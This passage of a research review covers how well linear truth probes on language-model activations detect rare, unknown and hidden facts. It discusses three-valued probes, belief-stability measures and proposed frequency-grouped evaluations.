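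Changes in wording could still lower a probe's accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Rare facts tend to appear in fewer different sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording helps a model connect a detail to a name. A typo may also have a larger effect in an obscure name than in a famous one, because the model has seen fewer variants of the obscure name. To test this, researchers could apply the same changes to common and rare facts and compare how much the probe's AUROC falls.

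### Entities the model has never seen

Most truth probes must classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that statements unknown to the model belong in neither category. Their example is the false statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. If a model has never encountered Bissau, a probe trained to label the model's activations for this statement "false" is fitted to what the researchers know rather than what the model knows.

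They propose three categories, defined by how much support the model's stored knowledge gives to a statement and to its negation:

- **True:** support for the statement reaches a threshold.
- **False:** support for the negation reaches a threshold.
- **Neither:** both fall short.

Support can't work like ordinary probability here. Someone who knows nothing about Brenda Johnston would sensibly give a probability of at least 99% to "Brenda Johnston was not born in Portland", because there are so many other cities. By that standard, the statement that she was born in Portland would count as false rather than unknown. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore don't require the values for a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

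Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), works in three stages:

1. It trains three linear classifiers, which separate true, false and neither statements from the rest. Each classifier looks for informative tokens in the part of the sentence that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", because the earlier words don't yet claim anything.
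2. It converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It uses held-out examples to turn the scores into a set of possible labels, a method called conformal prediction. The set might contain only "true", or both "true" and "neither" if the evidence is unclear.

The researchers choose how often the set should contain the right label, for example 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over statements like those in the held-out examples, so, like average accuracy, it can hide poor results on rare facts. If a tenth of the statements concern rare facts, the set could contain the right label for 95% of the common ones and only 45% of the rare ones, and the average would still be 90%.

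Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They found a signal for statements that were neither true nor false, distinct from the signals for true and false ones. Truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one scale, and common probes sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

This is good evidence that a probe can recognise some unfamiliar content instead of calling it false. But the "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Brzezinka's results show that activations can distinguish invented names even from obscure real ones, so a probe that recognises Staakess as unknown may not do the same for a small town that appears twice in the corpus. The true and false labels also come from real-world facts, so the training data can include statements about real cities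 that are labelled true even though a model has never learned them.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used this three-valued probe to study how easily a model's judgements change. Their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), first trains the probe to separate true statements from all others. They then label a group of "neither" statements as true, retrain the probe and test both versions on the same held-out true statements. The retraction rate is the share of the statements accepted by the first version that the second rejects. If the first accepts 300 and the second rejects six of those, the rate is 2%.

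The relabelled statements are either familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or claims about newly invented names. Dies and colleagues also ran a version without a probe, in which they put 100 of the statements into the prompt as context and asked the model to judge a real one. These are the median retraction rates across 21 models for that version:

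| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names resembling real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names resembling fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fiction, only claims true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements disrupted the models' answers more than familiar fiction did. The probes were far more stable than the answers, with retraction rates below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings. Unfamiliar statements often affected the probes at least as much as fiction did, but which had the larger effect varied by topic. The groups also differed in size. For cities, there were 350 affirmative fictional statements but 876 with invented names resembling real ones, so relabelling the second group changes more of the probe's training data.

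P-StaT provides little direct evidence of accuracy on rare facts, because it varies the familiarity of the relabelled statements, not of the true statements in the test. Dies and colleagues used a language model to suggest what the retracted statements had in common, and rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard", came up for 15 of the 21 models. Other themes included ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, and technical terms. Rarity may therefore have contributed to the retractions, but we can't tell how much without comparing retraction rates for common and rare concepts.

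### Facts a model never says

Probes can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and measure it by comparing two ways of ranking the same answers. For each question, they calculate how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs ranked properly) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

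They calculate K with scores based on the model's output probabilities, and again with a linear probe on its activations. By their definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than every output-based score. The subject's popularity can't affect the result, as was also the case when Orgad and colleagues ranked sampled answers.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 EntityQuestions questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, relations chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to mark them and added the correct answer if it was missing. Because the wrong answers came from the model itself, this test is much harder than telling a Hindi film from a Korean one.

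The probe's K was higher than that of the best output-based score for all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies considerably between models.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one.

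Some of these successes could be luck. If a question had 20 different wrong answers, a random order would put the correct one first about 5% of the time. The 9% corresponds to about 16% of the questions on which every sample was wrong, so chance would explain only part of the result with 20 wrong answers, and less with more. The added answers may also differ in style from those the model writes, which could help the probe identify them.

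Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's usual answer. The probe can only choose among answers the model samples, and Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% gain would be possible if those samples included the correct answers that the probe already ranks first.

Hidden knowledge might be especially common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro more often failed to recall facts it had stored when they came from little-viewed Wikipedia pages. A probe could therefore be more accurate on rare facts than we would expect from the model's answers. But the averages in *Inside-Out* combine popular and obscure subjects, so they don't show whether this happens.

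### Tests for rare facts

The most useful missing result is probe accuracy grouped by how often each fact appears in the training data. Wu and Wei's data could already provide a first version, grouped by the subject's fame. If their 36,000 test statements were spread evenly over the ten levels of fame, each level would have 3,600, enough to measure an accuracy of 65% to within about 1.6 points. But fame describes only the subject, and facts about a famous person can be rare. A better version would group the statements by how many training documents mention both the subject and the true object. This could be done for OLMo 3, whose training text is public and whose models Wu and Wei have already probed. Testing whether the model has stored each fact would then show whether probes fail on rare facts because the model lacks those facts or because its activations are hard to read.

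Each result also needs a baseline that uses only popularity. For paired statements, the subject's popularity alone is too weak a baseline because it scores 0.5 by design. A stronger baseline would use counts of how often the subject and object appear in the training text, separately and together. If the joint count separated true statements from false ones as well as the probe did, the test would not show that the probe detects anything beyond an association between two names. For models whose training text is not public, Wikipedia counts could approximate these.

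To make that baseline fail, researchers can choose false objects that appear with the subject about as often as the true one does. For example, Florence is a good false answer for where Dante died because it is strongly linked to him. This is harder for obscure subjects. If four documents mention a painter with her birthplace and none mentions her with any other town, no false birthplace will match. Researchers could then choose a town of similar size in the same region, or use wrong answers that the model itself produces, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

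A probe needs a "neither" class that covers real facts the model doesn't know as well as invented names. The labels should depend on whether the model being probed has stored the fact, so the same true statement might count as "true" for a large model and "neither" for a small one. The test should also include rare facts that the model has stored. Otherwise, a probe that had learned only to recognise familiarity could get a perfect score on obscure subjects by labelling every unfamiliar name "neither".
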